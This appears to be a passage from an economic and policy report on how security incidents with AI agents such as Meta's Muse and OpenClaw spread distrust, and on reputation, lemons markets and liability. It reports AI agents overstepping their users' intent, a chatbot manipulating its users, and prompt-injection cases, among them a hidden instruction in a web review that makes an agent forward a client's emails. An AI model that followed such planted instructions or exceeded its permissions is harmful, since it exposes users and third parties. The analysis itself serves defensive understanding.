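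In the first experiment, with 720 people, the chatbot itself was rated 4.53 after the misconduct and 2.63 in the comparison version (higher ratings are worse). Chatbot assistants in general were rated 3.93 and 2.74, so the effect on the group was more than 60% as large as the effect on the chatbot itself. Ratings of human assistants were also worse after the misconduct, at 3.49 against 2.67, and the difference between the effects on the two groups could have been due to chance.

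The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, with 684 people. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The average rating for AIs was 3.61 after the misconduct and 2.51 without it. The ratings for humans were almost the same in both cases, at 4.15 and 4.05. Several things had changed since the first experiment, including the name and the breadth of the group being rated, so it is uncertain why the double standard appeared only in the second.

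"Double standard" may be too strong. Even after Ezal's misconduct, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. They had also known many people but few AIs, so it was reasonable for them to learn more from one bad AI than from one bad human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this lack of experience may explain the spillover. If they are right, spillover should shrink as people get to know more agents.

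The experiments concern moral wrongs, in which the assistant itself chose to do harm. In a prompt injection, an outsider deceives the agent. Users might then blame the attacker, or they might worry even more about an agent that strangers can turn against them than about a dishonest one.

### Strange mistakes and unrelated tasks

Some failures damage trust more because a person would not have made them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to predict how well ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems. The version in the study did no better on problems that people find easy than on hard ones. But participants expected it to do better on the easy problems, and they lost more confidence when it failed one of these than when it failed a hard one.

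In a field experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but one group saw misunderstandings a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones. In the group that saw the stranger ones, belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more and trust fell 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3%, though these are only about 6 and 15 people.

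Prompt injection produces strange mistakes of this kind, since few human assistants would forward a manager's inbox because a stranger's email told them to. A user who judges agents by human standards may conclude that the agent cannot do anything properly, even tasks that involve no outside content. However, Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people generalise from one task to another for a single AI, not from one company's AI to another's.

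The same limit applies to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a preregistered experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, which is a strict standard for a single assistant because skill at one task can be some evidence of skill at another.

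Within each task, participants changed their minds only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. A user who reacted that cautiously to provider A's incident would raise the estimate for B to about 19%, not 29%. People may thus apply evidence too widely but react too little to each piece of it, and the two errors can partly cancel out. People may not react the same way to one dramatic incident, since these participants saw a series of small, harmless mistakes.

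Richardson, Sachin and Schecter's *One Bad Apple* (2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms, according to a summary by Biswas and colleagues.

### Evidence from AI agents

Research on agents themselves is more recent and less direct. *Are You Sure?* (2026) examined whether users notice attacks on their agents. In that study, people who had had bad experiences with AI rated their trust at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for the rest. The bad experiences may have lowered their trust, or distrustful people may remember more bad experiences. The comparison also doesn't separate trust in the product that failed from trust in other products.

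A survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has a similar problem. It asks people how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks "to agents" after a given type of failure. Someone who answers "unlikely" may be unwilling to use any agent for those tasks, or only the one that failed.

Users react to failures in different ways. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style survey about made-up answers, 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust. After seeing a single example, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". More often, participants kept their general confidence but became more careful when the stakes were high. A security incident should prompt something closer to this second reaction, since a user can keep asking an agent for restaurant ideas without giving it a payment card.

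Deliberate deception may lower trust less than one would expect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned that a chatbot had been trying to manipulate them. Among the 250 who had used it without any tool to expose its tactics, the average rating of how far they intended to rely on its advice fell from about 4.2 to 3.6. These ratings were for the chatbot that had deceived them, so trust in a blameless competitor would presumably have fallen less.

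Agents that work with other agents can also spread their checks too widely after one fails. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had models play a game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game when one teammate was always right and 2.1 when that teammate had failed once at the start, but only a quarter of those 2.1 checks were on the teammate that had failed. GPT-5.1 made nearly half of its checks on that teammate. The models could not see directly who had given the wrong answer, so rechecking everyone was not necessarily a mistake. After a real incident, users often don't know whether the model, the extension or the agent developer was at fault either. Chen ran each failure condition only ten times, and newer models may behave differently.

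There is fairly good evidence that one agent's failure lowers trust in others. But none of these studies measures how a publicised attack on one company's agent changes people's willingness to use another company's, so the size of the effect for security incidents is unknown.

### Reputation as common property

When customers judge all agents by one, a developer that saves money on security keeps the whole saving, while other developers bear part of the resulting loss of trust. Reputation is then like a shared pasture, where a farmer who grazes one animal too many gets all the extra milk but bears only part of the damage to the grass.

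This weakens one possible incentive for firms to protect themselves. In the earlier example of two connected firms, protection cost $240,000, and the prospect of also losing $400,000 in business after a breach made it worthwhile for each firm. That assumed the breached firm bore the whole loss of business. If it bore only a quarter and other developers bore the rest, protection would save it $198,000 if its partner was unprotected, or $220,000 if its partner was protected, both less than the cost. A firm with an unprotected partner would have to bear at least five-sixths of the lost business for protection to cover its cost.

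A careful firm also gains less when a rival fails. It might hope to win the rival's customers, as 1mind did when Drift closed, but some of them will stop using agents altogether. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research on how competition for customers can push firms to spend more on safety, even too much, and how spillovers weaken that incentive. The review also finds that reputation can make up for customers' lack of information about safety, but less effectively as the number of competitors grows.

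Repeated incidents can further weaken the incentive to prevent them. In the Bayesian example, the first incident raises the estimate for B by 19 percentage points and the second by about 18, but the third adds only 3. Once users are nearly certain that all agents share a flaw, another failure reduces trust in the developer responsible very little, so a developer gains little by preventing one.

Model developers may escape their share of the blame because users see the agent's name and may not know which model it runs on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this formally by assuming that a model provider suffers no direct loss of reputation from accidents and that only the firms building on its model bear the costs. Those firms can pay the provider for extra safety training, which gives it some reason to invest, but they will pay only for what protects their own business.

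Shared reputation gives each firm a stake in its competitors' security. A developer with half the market would bear roughly half of any general loss of trust, so it might gain from helping smaller rivals fix their flaws. A developer with 1% of the market would leave that to others.

How people describe an incident may affect how far the loss of trust spreads. In another study by Longoni and colleagues, with 299 participants, an algorithm's failure affected judgments of another algorithm more than a brand's failure affected judgments of another brand (ratings of 5.14 and 4.21). Coverage that blames a named company's decisions may therefore harm other developers less than coverage that blames "AI". It would also leave more of the loss with the company that could have prevented it.

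### The market for lemons

In the extreme case, careful firms leave the market because customers cannot recognise them. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970 with the example of used cars, where sellers know whether a car is a "lemon" and buyers do not.

In a version of Akerlof's example, every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every sale could benefit both. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If those values are spread evenly from zero to $10,000, the average car on sale is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $10,000. At a lower price, the owners of the better cars will not sell, and the average value falls again. The same problem arises at every price, so nobody trades.

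A similar process could begin with a loss of trust in agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents come from careful developers. A careful developer's agent is worth $100 a year to a user and costs $65 to supply. A careless developer's agent is worth $40, after allowing for the harm it may do, and costs $20 to supply. Users cannot tell the two kinds apart, so they will pay the average value of $70, and careful developers make a small profit. After a well-publicised incident, users come to believe that only 40% of agents come from careful developers, so they will pay only $64. Careful developers now lose money on every sale and leave the market. Once users realise that only careless developers remain, the price falls to $40.

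The market for agents has not collapsed in this way, and the number of users has been growing. Akerlof's model also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but even a careful developer may not know how easily an attacker could hijack its agent. Careful firms are more likely to stay in the market but spend less on security. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes this point about AI products whose safety customers cannot check. Many extensions are free, so their prices cannot fall. Distrustful users would instead refuse to install them or give them access.

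A developer can prevent this unravelling if it can send a signal that a careless competitor cannot afford to copy. Suppose a developer promises to pay a user $1,000 after any incident. If a careful developer's agent has a 2% chance of an incident each year, the promise costs $20 a year on average, and the developer still makes $15 at a price of $100. If a careless developer's agent has a 10% chance, the same promise costs $100. The careless developer would lose $20 by making the same offer at $100, but makes $20 by selling without the promise at $40. Users can then trust an agent that comes with the guarantee, even though they cannot inspect it.

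The guarantee works only if the developer can pay. An attack that hit all of a small developer's customers at once could bankrupt it, and the guarantee doesn't cover outsiders such as the client whose emails the agent reads. Trustworthy quality marks could also help users tell careful developers from careless ones. Telling users that agents differ worked in the experiment on state benefits, but it is less reliable in a market because careless developers can make the same claim.

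A firm's track record is the most familiar protection against lemons, but it may work poorly for agents. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that language model agents lack the grounding that reputation systems need. A developer can replace the model, extensions or permissions behind a product without changing its name, so last year's record may describe a different agent. When extensions come from anonymous authors, as on ClawHub, the name can change too, which leaves the marketplace as the only party to the transaction with a lasting name to protect.

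## Do people and organisations stop using agents after an incident?

Some stop, but it is hard to tell how many or for how long. Someone who tells a pollster they trust agents less may keep using one because it saves them an hour a day. Another person may keep the agent but disconnect their bank account, which leaves the maker's user count unchanged. The most complete records from 2026 are about Meta's Muse, a personal agent for consumers, and OpenClaw, after attackers had filled its marketplace with malicious skills.

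### Muse's first ten weeks

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Users connect their online accounts to it, and it can send email, book travel and buy things for them. Each user's agent runs on its own cloud machine.

Reports of flaws began within two weeks. On 22 September, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described one that Meta had not yet patched. Three days later, The Information reported another, which an outside researcher had found through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. This second flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's cloud machine, including their emails and files. According to *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2026), Meta initially gave the flaw the third-highest rating on its five-point severity scale and was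 adding a clearer safety warning to Muse.

Some incidents involved no attacker. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described a man who let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. The agent agreed a price, gave the buyer the man's address and arranged a pickup without the man realising that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

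In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) drew on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee received bank balances that weren't his during a chat about fishing. Another received a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she did not recall letting Muse read. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made up the information. In *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), Meta said that employees test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have, and that Android users choose whether to let an app see their notifications.

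Hallucination could explain the bank balances, although Paul could not establish whether they belonged to real people. But Paul reproduced the access to Signal with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, so hallucination cannot explain it. Muse read the messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using permissions from its initial setup. Constantin (2026) notes in *'An extreme privacy violation'* that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

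Two days after Paul's article, the security firm NebuSec disclosed the most serious flaw. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a malicious page could take a user's conversations and stored memories without triggering an approval prompt. By combining this flaw with others, the researchers took over the user's whole cloud machine, including the credentials for connected accounts. They did this in a laboratory and did not reach other users' machines. NebuSec said Muse's team had fixed all the flaws, but Meta had not confirmed this.

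### What Muse's growth can show

Muse grew quickly through the autumn. The published figures use different measures, however, and none dates from after the November reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | An unpatched flaw | About 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks (an outside estimate) |
| 25–28 September | The bug-bounty flaw, the Marketplace sale | None |
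| 21 October | No new incident | More than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada |
| 18–20 November | The internal posts, NebuSec's attack | More than 10 million downloads since launch |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the October figure, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). It can reflect reactions to September's flaws but not to November's. If each download led to one account, Muse gained about 1.4 million users a week in its first two weeks and at least 1.7 million a week in the following month. Growth therefore did not obviously slow after the September reports.

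Muse might still have grown faster without the September reports. Meta was promoting it heavily to the 3.6 billion users of its other apps. If the reports put off one potential user in six, Muse would otherwise have reached 12 million accounts, but nobody could tell that from the 10 million total alone. Download and account totals also don't fall when people leave, so someone who deleted Muse on 26 September because of the reports still counts towards both.

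Zuckerberg also gave figures that better show how much people relied on Muse. About a quarter of the account holders used it every day, and more than a quarter had bought something through it, spending over $200 on average, according to 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026). More than 2.5 million people therefore let a new agent spend money, many of them presumably after the first flaws became public. They may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or never heard of the flaws.

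These figures cast some doubt on an argument Zuckerberg has made against industry-wide safety standards. As Paul summarises it, companies already have reasons to build safe products, because they want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal trouble. The first reason is weak if users keep arriving whatever they read. Meta did add a warning and apparently fixed NebuSec's flaws, so some pressure was working, but the user figures don't suggest that it came from customers.

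To isolate the effect of an incident, Meta could compare daily use and account connections just before and just after the news, among people who had and had not seen it. A survey could also ask the same people the same questions before and after an incident. General polls, such as AP-NORC's from October 2026, show that many Americans worry about AI, but that worry could come from job losses, chatbots or a film as easily as from Muse. Interviews have the same weakness. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), the security expert Hed Kovetz would not trust Muse, Dots or any other commercial agent with sensitive accounts. Kovetz's reason, that technology firms had rushed these products to market, would have applied with or without a particular incident.

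### How employers and governments treated OpenClaw

Organisations reacted to OpenClaw more visibly, and some did so before anything had gone wrong. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes a WIRED article, reports that Jason Grad, head of the internet-proxy company Massive, warned 20 employees on 26 January to keep the agent off company hardware and work accounts. None of them had installed it, and the first malicious skill appeared on ClawHub a day later. Grad called the company's policy "mitigate first, investigate second". A ban like this responds to what an agent could do, so it should not be counted as trust lost through the ClawHub campaign.

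Other bans soon followed the campaign. By 7 February the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had banned OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). In March, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several of them had to declare existing installations so that these could be checked and possibly removed. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

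China imposed its restrictions during a nationwide surge in OpenClaw adoption, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The security company Adversa AI reports that Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei were offering businesses up to 5 million yuan to build on OpenClaw. Meanwhile, people on Chinese resale sites had begun charging worried users to uninstall it, as The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports. The government kept OpenClaw away from state banks and its own files while encouraging private firms to experiment, so an average of China's trust in the agent would have hidden both reactions.

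A few organisations softened their position after looking more closely. The software company Valere banned OpenClaw on 29 January because an agent on one developer's machine could have reached its clients' card details and code. A week later it let its researchers run the agent on an old computer, and then gave a team 60 days to find out whether they could make it safe for business. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, told WIRED that whoever managed this would "have a winner".

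Counting official bans also overstates how many people stopped. Bitdefender had found hundreds of OpenClaw installations on business networks, often without the employer's knowledge, and a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* warned companies that developers often install it without formal review. An employee who moves the agent to a personal laptop technically complies with the ban, but the company's data may be no safer.

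### One product or every agent

Whether these restrictions hurt other developers depends on how widely organisations drew them.

| Who | Date in 2026 | What the restriction covered |
|---|---|---|
| Massive and Valere | January | OpenClaw |
| Naver, Kakao and Danggeun | By 7 February | OpenClaw |
| Chinese state bodies | March | OpenClaw |
| "Most organizations", according to OpenClaw | September | Agent platforms like OpenClaw |
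| JPMorgan Chase | November | Any agent acting in a customer's account |
| Amazon | November | Muse, alongside a dispute over Perplexity's agents |

The early bans named one product, which left room for competitors. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that Perplexity used its first developer conference to present its own agent as a more secure alternative. In February, AI.com was already advertising an easier version of OpenClaw with stronger security. Willison (2026), who writes about software, thought the product did not seem to exist yet, since customers could only reserve a name.

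By autumn the restrictions were broader. Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, that IT departments in most organisations ban "agentic platforms like OpenClaw altogether" by default. Lin had a reason to stress these bans, because the post announced a version of OpenClaw meant to solve the problem, but a project seldom publicises that most companies ban its product. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not allow agents to enter customers' accounts and act for them.

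The decision-makers had also changed, so this may not be distrust spreading from one agent to the rest. An employer chooses which software to install and can reject OpenClaw while accepting another agent. A bank often sees only a login that looks like a customer's, so it may find it easier to refuse all agents than to judge each one. Amazon also has a commercial interest in having customers browse its site themselves. Nobody can say how much of JPMorgan's and Amazon's caution came from distrust of Muse and OpenClaw without knowing what the two companies would have done if those agents had behaved perfectly.

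Ma reports that the network upgrades companies need to enforce blanket restrictions on agents may be contributing to a recent surge in outages. If so, the restrictions are also disrupting service for customers who have never used an agent.

### Did OpenClaw lose its users?

By late April, OpenClaw's downloads had fallen to about half their peak, according to Machine Heart's *Can OpenClaw’s Hype Survive After Downloads Halve and Daily Updates Spark Backlash?* (2026). The bans and the malicious skills may have contributed, but there were other causes. Machine Heart mentions complaints about constant updates and a general cooling of enthusiasm for agents. The blogger Glukhov, in *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, argues that users found the agent unreliable on longer tasks and gives more weight to a change in access to Anthropic's models. Downloads also fall naturally once most curious people have tried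 a product.

OpenClaw kept gaining stars on GitHub, which users give to projects that interest them, but more slowly than at first. It had 196,000 in mid-February, less than three months after it began, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) puts the total at about 388,000 by 26 August. The average gain fell from about 2,400 stars a day in the first period to about 1,000 in the second. Stars are free to give and measure interest, so the slowdown fits a loss of trust and fading novelty equally well.

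### What happened to rivals after data breaches

Research on data breaches has better measurements because listed companies have share prices and researchers can study many incidents at once. In an event study, researchers compare how a company's share price moved after an announcement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. Economists call it contagion when one company's breach also lowers its rivals' share prices, and a competition effect when those prices rise because investors expect the rivals to win customers.

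A breach at one firm can help or hurt its rivals. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* examined 118 breaches between 2010 and 2017 and found a competition effect, meaning that investors expected rivals to gain from the breached firm's trouble. But shares in other US retailers fell after thieves stole customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013. How far they fell depended partly on a retailer's size and on how closely its products resembled Target's. This fits the Bayesian example of providers A and B.

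The two effects can also cancel out. If fear of a shared weakness takes 2% off a rival's value and the prospect of new customers adds 2%, the share price doesn't change, and an event study won't detect either effect. Agents that share a model and extensions should be more exposed to contagion than ordinary retailers, while those that can show they work differently should gain more from a rival's failure.

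Reported share price losses at breached firms are small and fairly brief. Comparitech, a website that reviews technology products, found that share prices fell to an average low of 1.4% below their earlier level 41 business days after a breach and had recovered by day 53. The recovery was less complete than this implies, because the same shares had risen 7.3% in the six months before disclosure, mostly along with the market, and at that pace would have gained about 3% more by day 53. Comparitech also found that leaks of highly sensitive data, such as social security numbers, hurt prices less than leaks of email addresses did, which suggests that share prices don't track the harm to customers.

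Meta's share price would show a loss of trust in Muse only if the loss were enormous, because the price reflects an advertising business with $64.6 billion in quarterly revenue. According to 财联社, Meta's shares had their best month since 2022 in September, helped by Muse's early success. The first flaws became public that same month. OpenClaw is an open-source project, so it has no share price.

Customers' behaviour is more direct evidence. Janakiraman and colleagues (2018) compared purchases at a retailer before and after it announced a breach. Customers spent less and moved some of their spending to the retailer's other sales channels, which the breach had not affected. They changed how they dealt with the company more than they left it, much like a Muse user who disconnects a bank account. In *Spillover effects of data breach on consumer perceptions*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2024) studied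 how one online retailer's breach affects the risk consumers see in other retailers and their intention to shop there. The experience with Muse suggests that stated intentions may be a poor guide to what people do.

Share prices also react to good news about security. In the study of 118 breaches, investors responded to 98 announcements of security spending by raising the value of the spender's competitors as well, apparently expecting them to share some of the benefit. A firm that pays to repair trust in its own product may therefore also repair its rivals' reputations, without being able to charge them.

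### Winning trust back

How a company should respond to an incident depends on what people think went wrong. In experiments published in 2004, the management researcher Peter Kim and colleagues found that an apology restored more trust than a denial after an accusation of incompetence, but a denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. A denial did worse if evidence of guilt came out later. By explaining that the model had invented the odd bank balances, Meta admitted incompetence to rule out a leak. Given these findings, that was a reasonable choice, provided nobody later shows that the balances were real.

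Compensation has a less predictable effect. Sony offered its customers free products and services after data was stolen from its PlayStation Network in 2011. Sigi Goode and colleagues surveyed 144 customers when Sony announced the breach and again after it compensated them, and found that their reactions depended on how the offer compared with what they had expected. Users of a free agent or extension often have nobody to compensate them, as was the case for ClawHub's users.

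A fix should help most when outsiders can verify it. NebuSec's statement that Muse's flaws are gone is more credible than the same statement from Meta would be, since NebuSec gains nothing by praising the product. But it covers only the flaws NebuSec found. OpenClaw has tried a larger fix with its enterprise version, which Monitor's *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026) describes as an attempt to rescue the original product's reputation after mass bans. The enterprise version was still in development when Lin announced it, ten months after the project began and eight months after the first bans.

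Governments can restore access much faster. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the ban ended on 30 June, although the stronger model returned only to US organisations that the government had approved. In the last week of the ban, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model at the administration's request. This may have been a spillover from the Anthropic case, although officials were already worried about the hacking ability of such models in general. The episode also doesn't show whether Anthropic's customers wanted to return once they were allowed to.

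### When less trust is an improvement

Whether a fall in trust does harm depends partly on how much the abandoned agents were costing people other than their users. In an invented example, an agent with access to a bank account saves its user $60 a year, and an incident costs the user $1,000 and other people $500. The chance of an incident each year is 3% if the agent's developer is careful and 10% if the developer is careless.

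| Per user, per year | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | $60 | $60 |
| Expected loss to the user | $30 | $100 |
| Net effect on the user | +$30 | −$40 |
| Expected loss to others | $15 | $50 |
| Net effect on everyone | +$15 | −$90 |

At first, users trust both careful and careless agents too much. They think every agent has a 2% chance of an incident, or an expected loss of $20, so they use both kinds. After a well-publicised failure, they raise their estimate to 8%, or $80, and stop using both. If 70% of them had the careful agent, users lose an average of $9 each by quitting. But the careless agents had been doing so much damage to outsiders that, when losses to other people are included, quitting produces a net gain of $16.50 per user, so even a crude overreaction can leave society better off.

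A general retreat is still wasteful, because the careful agent's users leave too. If users could tell the two kinds of agent apart, only the careless agent's users would leave, and the others would keep a benefit that averages $21 per user across the whole group. If 90% of users had started with the careful agent, the general retreat would do more harm than good, even after counting the effects on outsiders. Whether the retreat after an incident is beneficial overall therefore depends on how many agents deserve to lose their users, which nobody has measured.

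The reports about Muse justify some kinds of distrust better than others. Meta employees were surprised that Muse could read Signal messages, which means they had underestimated the access they had given it. An Android user who then checks those permissions is correcting a mistake. iPhone users have less reason to worry about this problem. NebuSec said its attack succeeded even though each of Muse's protective controls worked as designed, so users have some reason to doubt other agents that open web pages and rely on similar controls. The made-up bank balances are a reason to doubt what Muse tells its users, but weak evidence that it leaks anyone's data.

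Institutions are better equipped than consumers to tell secure agents from insecure ones. Valere banned the agent completely, then a week later put it on an old computer to find out what was wrong with it. A bank that refuses every agent avoids the cost of such tests, but it treats a developer that has spent heavily on security the same as one that has spent nothing.

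## Can liability and insurance make those who create the risk pay for it?

Legal liability makes a firm compensate the people it harms, so a firm that expects to be liable has a reason to prevent the harm. Insurance turns the risk of one very large payment into a yearly premium, which can be lower for firms that take more care. Both depend on showing whose failure caused the loss, which is often difficult with AI agents. Meanwhile, several of the largest American banks changed their terms in late 2026 so that customers bear the losses their agents cause.

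### How liability changes a provider's decision

Suppose an agent provider can cut the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 0.5% by spending $60,000 a year. A breach would cost the provider $1 million and outsiders $9 million. The protection saves the provider an average of $15,000 a year (1.5% of $1 million), so the provider does not buy it. Counting everyone's losses, it would save $150,000 a year.

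If the provider had to compensate outsiders in full after every breach, it would count the whole $150,000 and pay for the protection. But outsiders can claim only when they can trace the harm to the provider. If they can do so half the time, protection saves the provider $15,000 in its own losses and $67,500 in compensation, which is more than it costs. If they can do so one time in three, the provider breaks even, because the $15,000 and $45,000 it saves add up to the cost of protection.

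The same threshold applies when courts award less than the full loss. If outsiders trace half of all breaches and courts award half the loss in those cases, the provider pays for only a quarter of the total harm and does not act. Courts could make up for poor tracing by raising damages. If victims traced one breach in five, damages two-thirds higher than the harm would be enough to make this provider act. A provider would then owe $15 million for a breach traced to it, which many could not pay.

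These figures are based on strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes apply a test from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion. Under this test, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average, so the provider is negligent if it does not spend the $60,000.

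| Share of breaches traced | Provider's yearly cost without protection | With protection, under strict liability | With protection, under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| One in four | $65,000 | $76,250 | $65,000 |
| One in three | $80,000 | $80,000 | $65,000 |
| Half | $110,000 | $87,500 | $65,000 |
| All | $200,000 | $110,000 | $65,000 |

Negligence can work with fewer breaches traced, only one in four, because a careful provider owes no compensation at all. But it requires a court to decide what careful conduct was, which strict liability does not. Defences against prompt injection are partial and change quickly, so a judge in 2029 might struggle to decide what a reasonable developer would have done in 2026.

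Under a negligence rule, outsiders also bear an average loss of $45,000 a year from breaches that happen despite the protection, and the provider can ignore this loss when it decides how many agents to sell. In Choi's model, a negligence rule therefore mainly corrects weak defences, while strict liability can also correct excessive deployment.

### Who could have stopped the attack most cheaply

One influential view is that the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply, should pay for it. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed putting the loss on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on that comparison. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a liability framework for agents, cites their article.

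Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a review on a hotel's website. A hotel-search extension returns the page to an engineering firm's agent, the model follows the instruction, and the agent forwards a client's emails to the attacker. The attacker could have prevented the harm at no cost, but nobody can find them. Suppose also that 1,000 firms use the same agent and extension, and that attacks like this cost outsiders $500,000 a year. The costs and effects that follow are invented.

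| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if only this party acts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Search for and remove hidden text | $1,000,000 across 10,000 sites | $300,000 | −$700,000 |
| Extension author | Strip invisible text from pages | $20,000 | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| Model developer | Train the model against such attacks | $200,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent developer | Ask the user before writing to a new address | $100,000, including users' time | $400,000 | $300,000 |
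| Deployers | Set up the same rule for themselves | $300,000 across 1,000 firms | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The extension author's precaution is the cheapest, but the agent developer's has the largest net benefit because one change protects all 1,000 firms. If the law could hold only one party liable, it should choose the agent developer. The filter would still be worth adding, because it would cost $20,000 and prevent 30% of the remaining $100,000 in losses, or $30,000.

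A liable agent developer would have a reason to pay the extension author to add that filter, or to refuse extensions without one. This works only if the developer knows who wrote the extension. When authors are anonymous, as on ClawHub, the marketplace may be the only party that can set such conditions, which is an argument for making it share the liability.

Different assumptions would change the answer. If users approve every message without reading it, the agent developer's precaution does little. The model developer's training might also protect many other agents, which would make it more cost-effective than the table shows. The least-cost avoider also varies with the type of attack. In the Drift theft, it was probably Salesloft, which stored the tokens. It may be the deployer if the deployer switches off an approval step to save time.

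*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that when no one could have prevented a harm at a reasonable cost, holding a person responsible for the agent deters nothing and may seem unfair. This overlooks the person's decision to use an agent for that task at all. The paper also proposes "A-corps", limited-liability entities built around AI agents, and argues that limited liability would encourage people to adopt them. Unless an A-corp had to hold enough money or insurance, its owner could profit from a risky agent while the company had nothing left to compensate victims. To address this, the paper suggests that courts could make owners pay more often if experience showed a need.

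### Why victims often cannot recover

When victims can't sue the attacker, they are left to sue the companies that failed to stop the attack, and each company can blame another. The model developer might blame the firm for giving the agent too much access, and the firm might blame the extension's maker. Some legal systems let a victim collect the full amount from any one of several responsible companies, which then divide the bill. The victim doesn't have to work out each company's share, but lawyers are encouraged to pursue the richest company, which may have had little control over the attack.

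Victims can also lose a claim because of their own mistakes. In Tennessee, for example, a person who is 49% responsible for a $10,000 loss can recover $5,100, while one who is 50% responsible recovers nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies how mock jurors respond to these "liability cliffs" when generative AI is involved. The rule matters for agents because the user has nearly always granted the permissions that made the harm possible.

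Some companies are too poor to pay for the damage they cause. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so one with $3 million treats a $10 million breach as a $3 million loss. Cutting the chance of a breach by 1.5 percentage points is then worth only $45,000 to the firm, and it will not spend $60,000 to do so even if victims trace every breach. The provider in the example would need at least $4 million at stake to justify that spending. Most extension authors have far less, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to change their behaviour.

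A user or deployer often accepts contract terms that limit what the provider must pay. Those terms usually do not bind outsiders such as the client, who never signed them.

Liability also leaves out some losses, since courts do not generally compensate a business merely because someone else's accident frightened its customers. Suppose the breach also leads people to give up $5 million worth of useful work by other companies' agents. Protection would then save society another $75,000 a year, for a total of $225,000. A $200,000 precaution would be worth buying for society, but the provider would reject it even with perfect tracing and full compensation for everyone who can sue.

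### What European law covers

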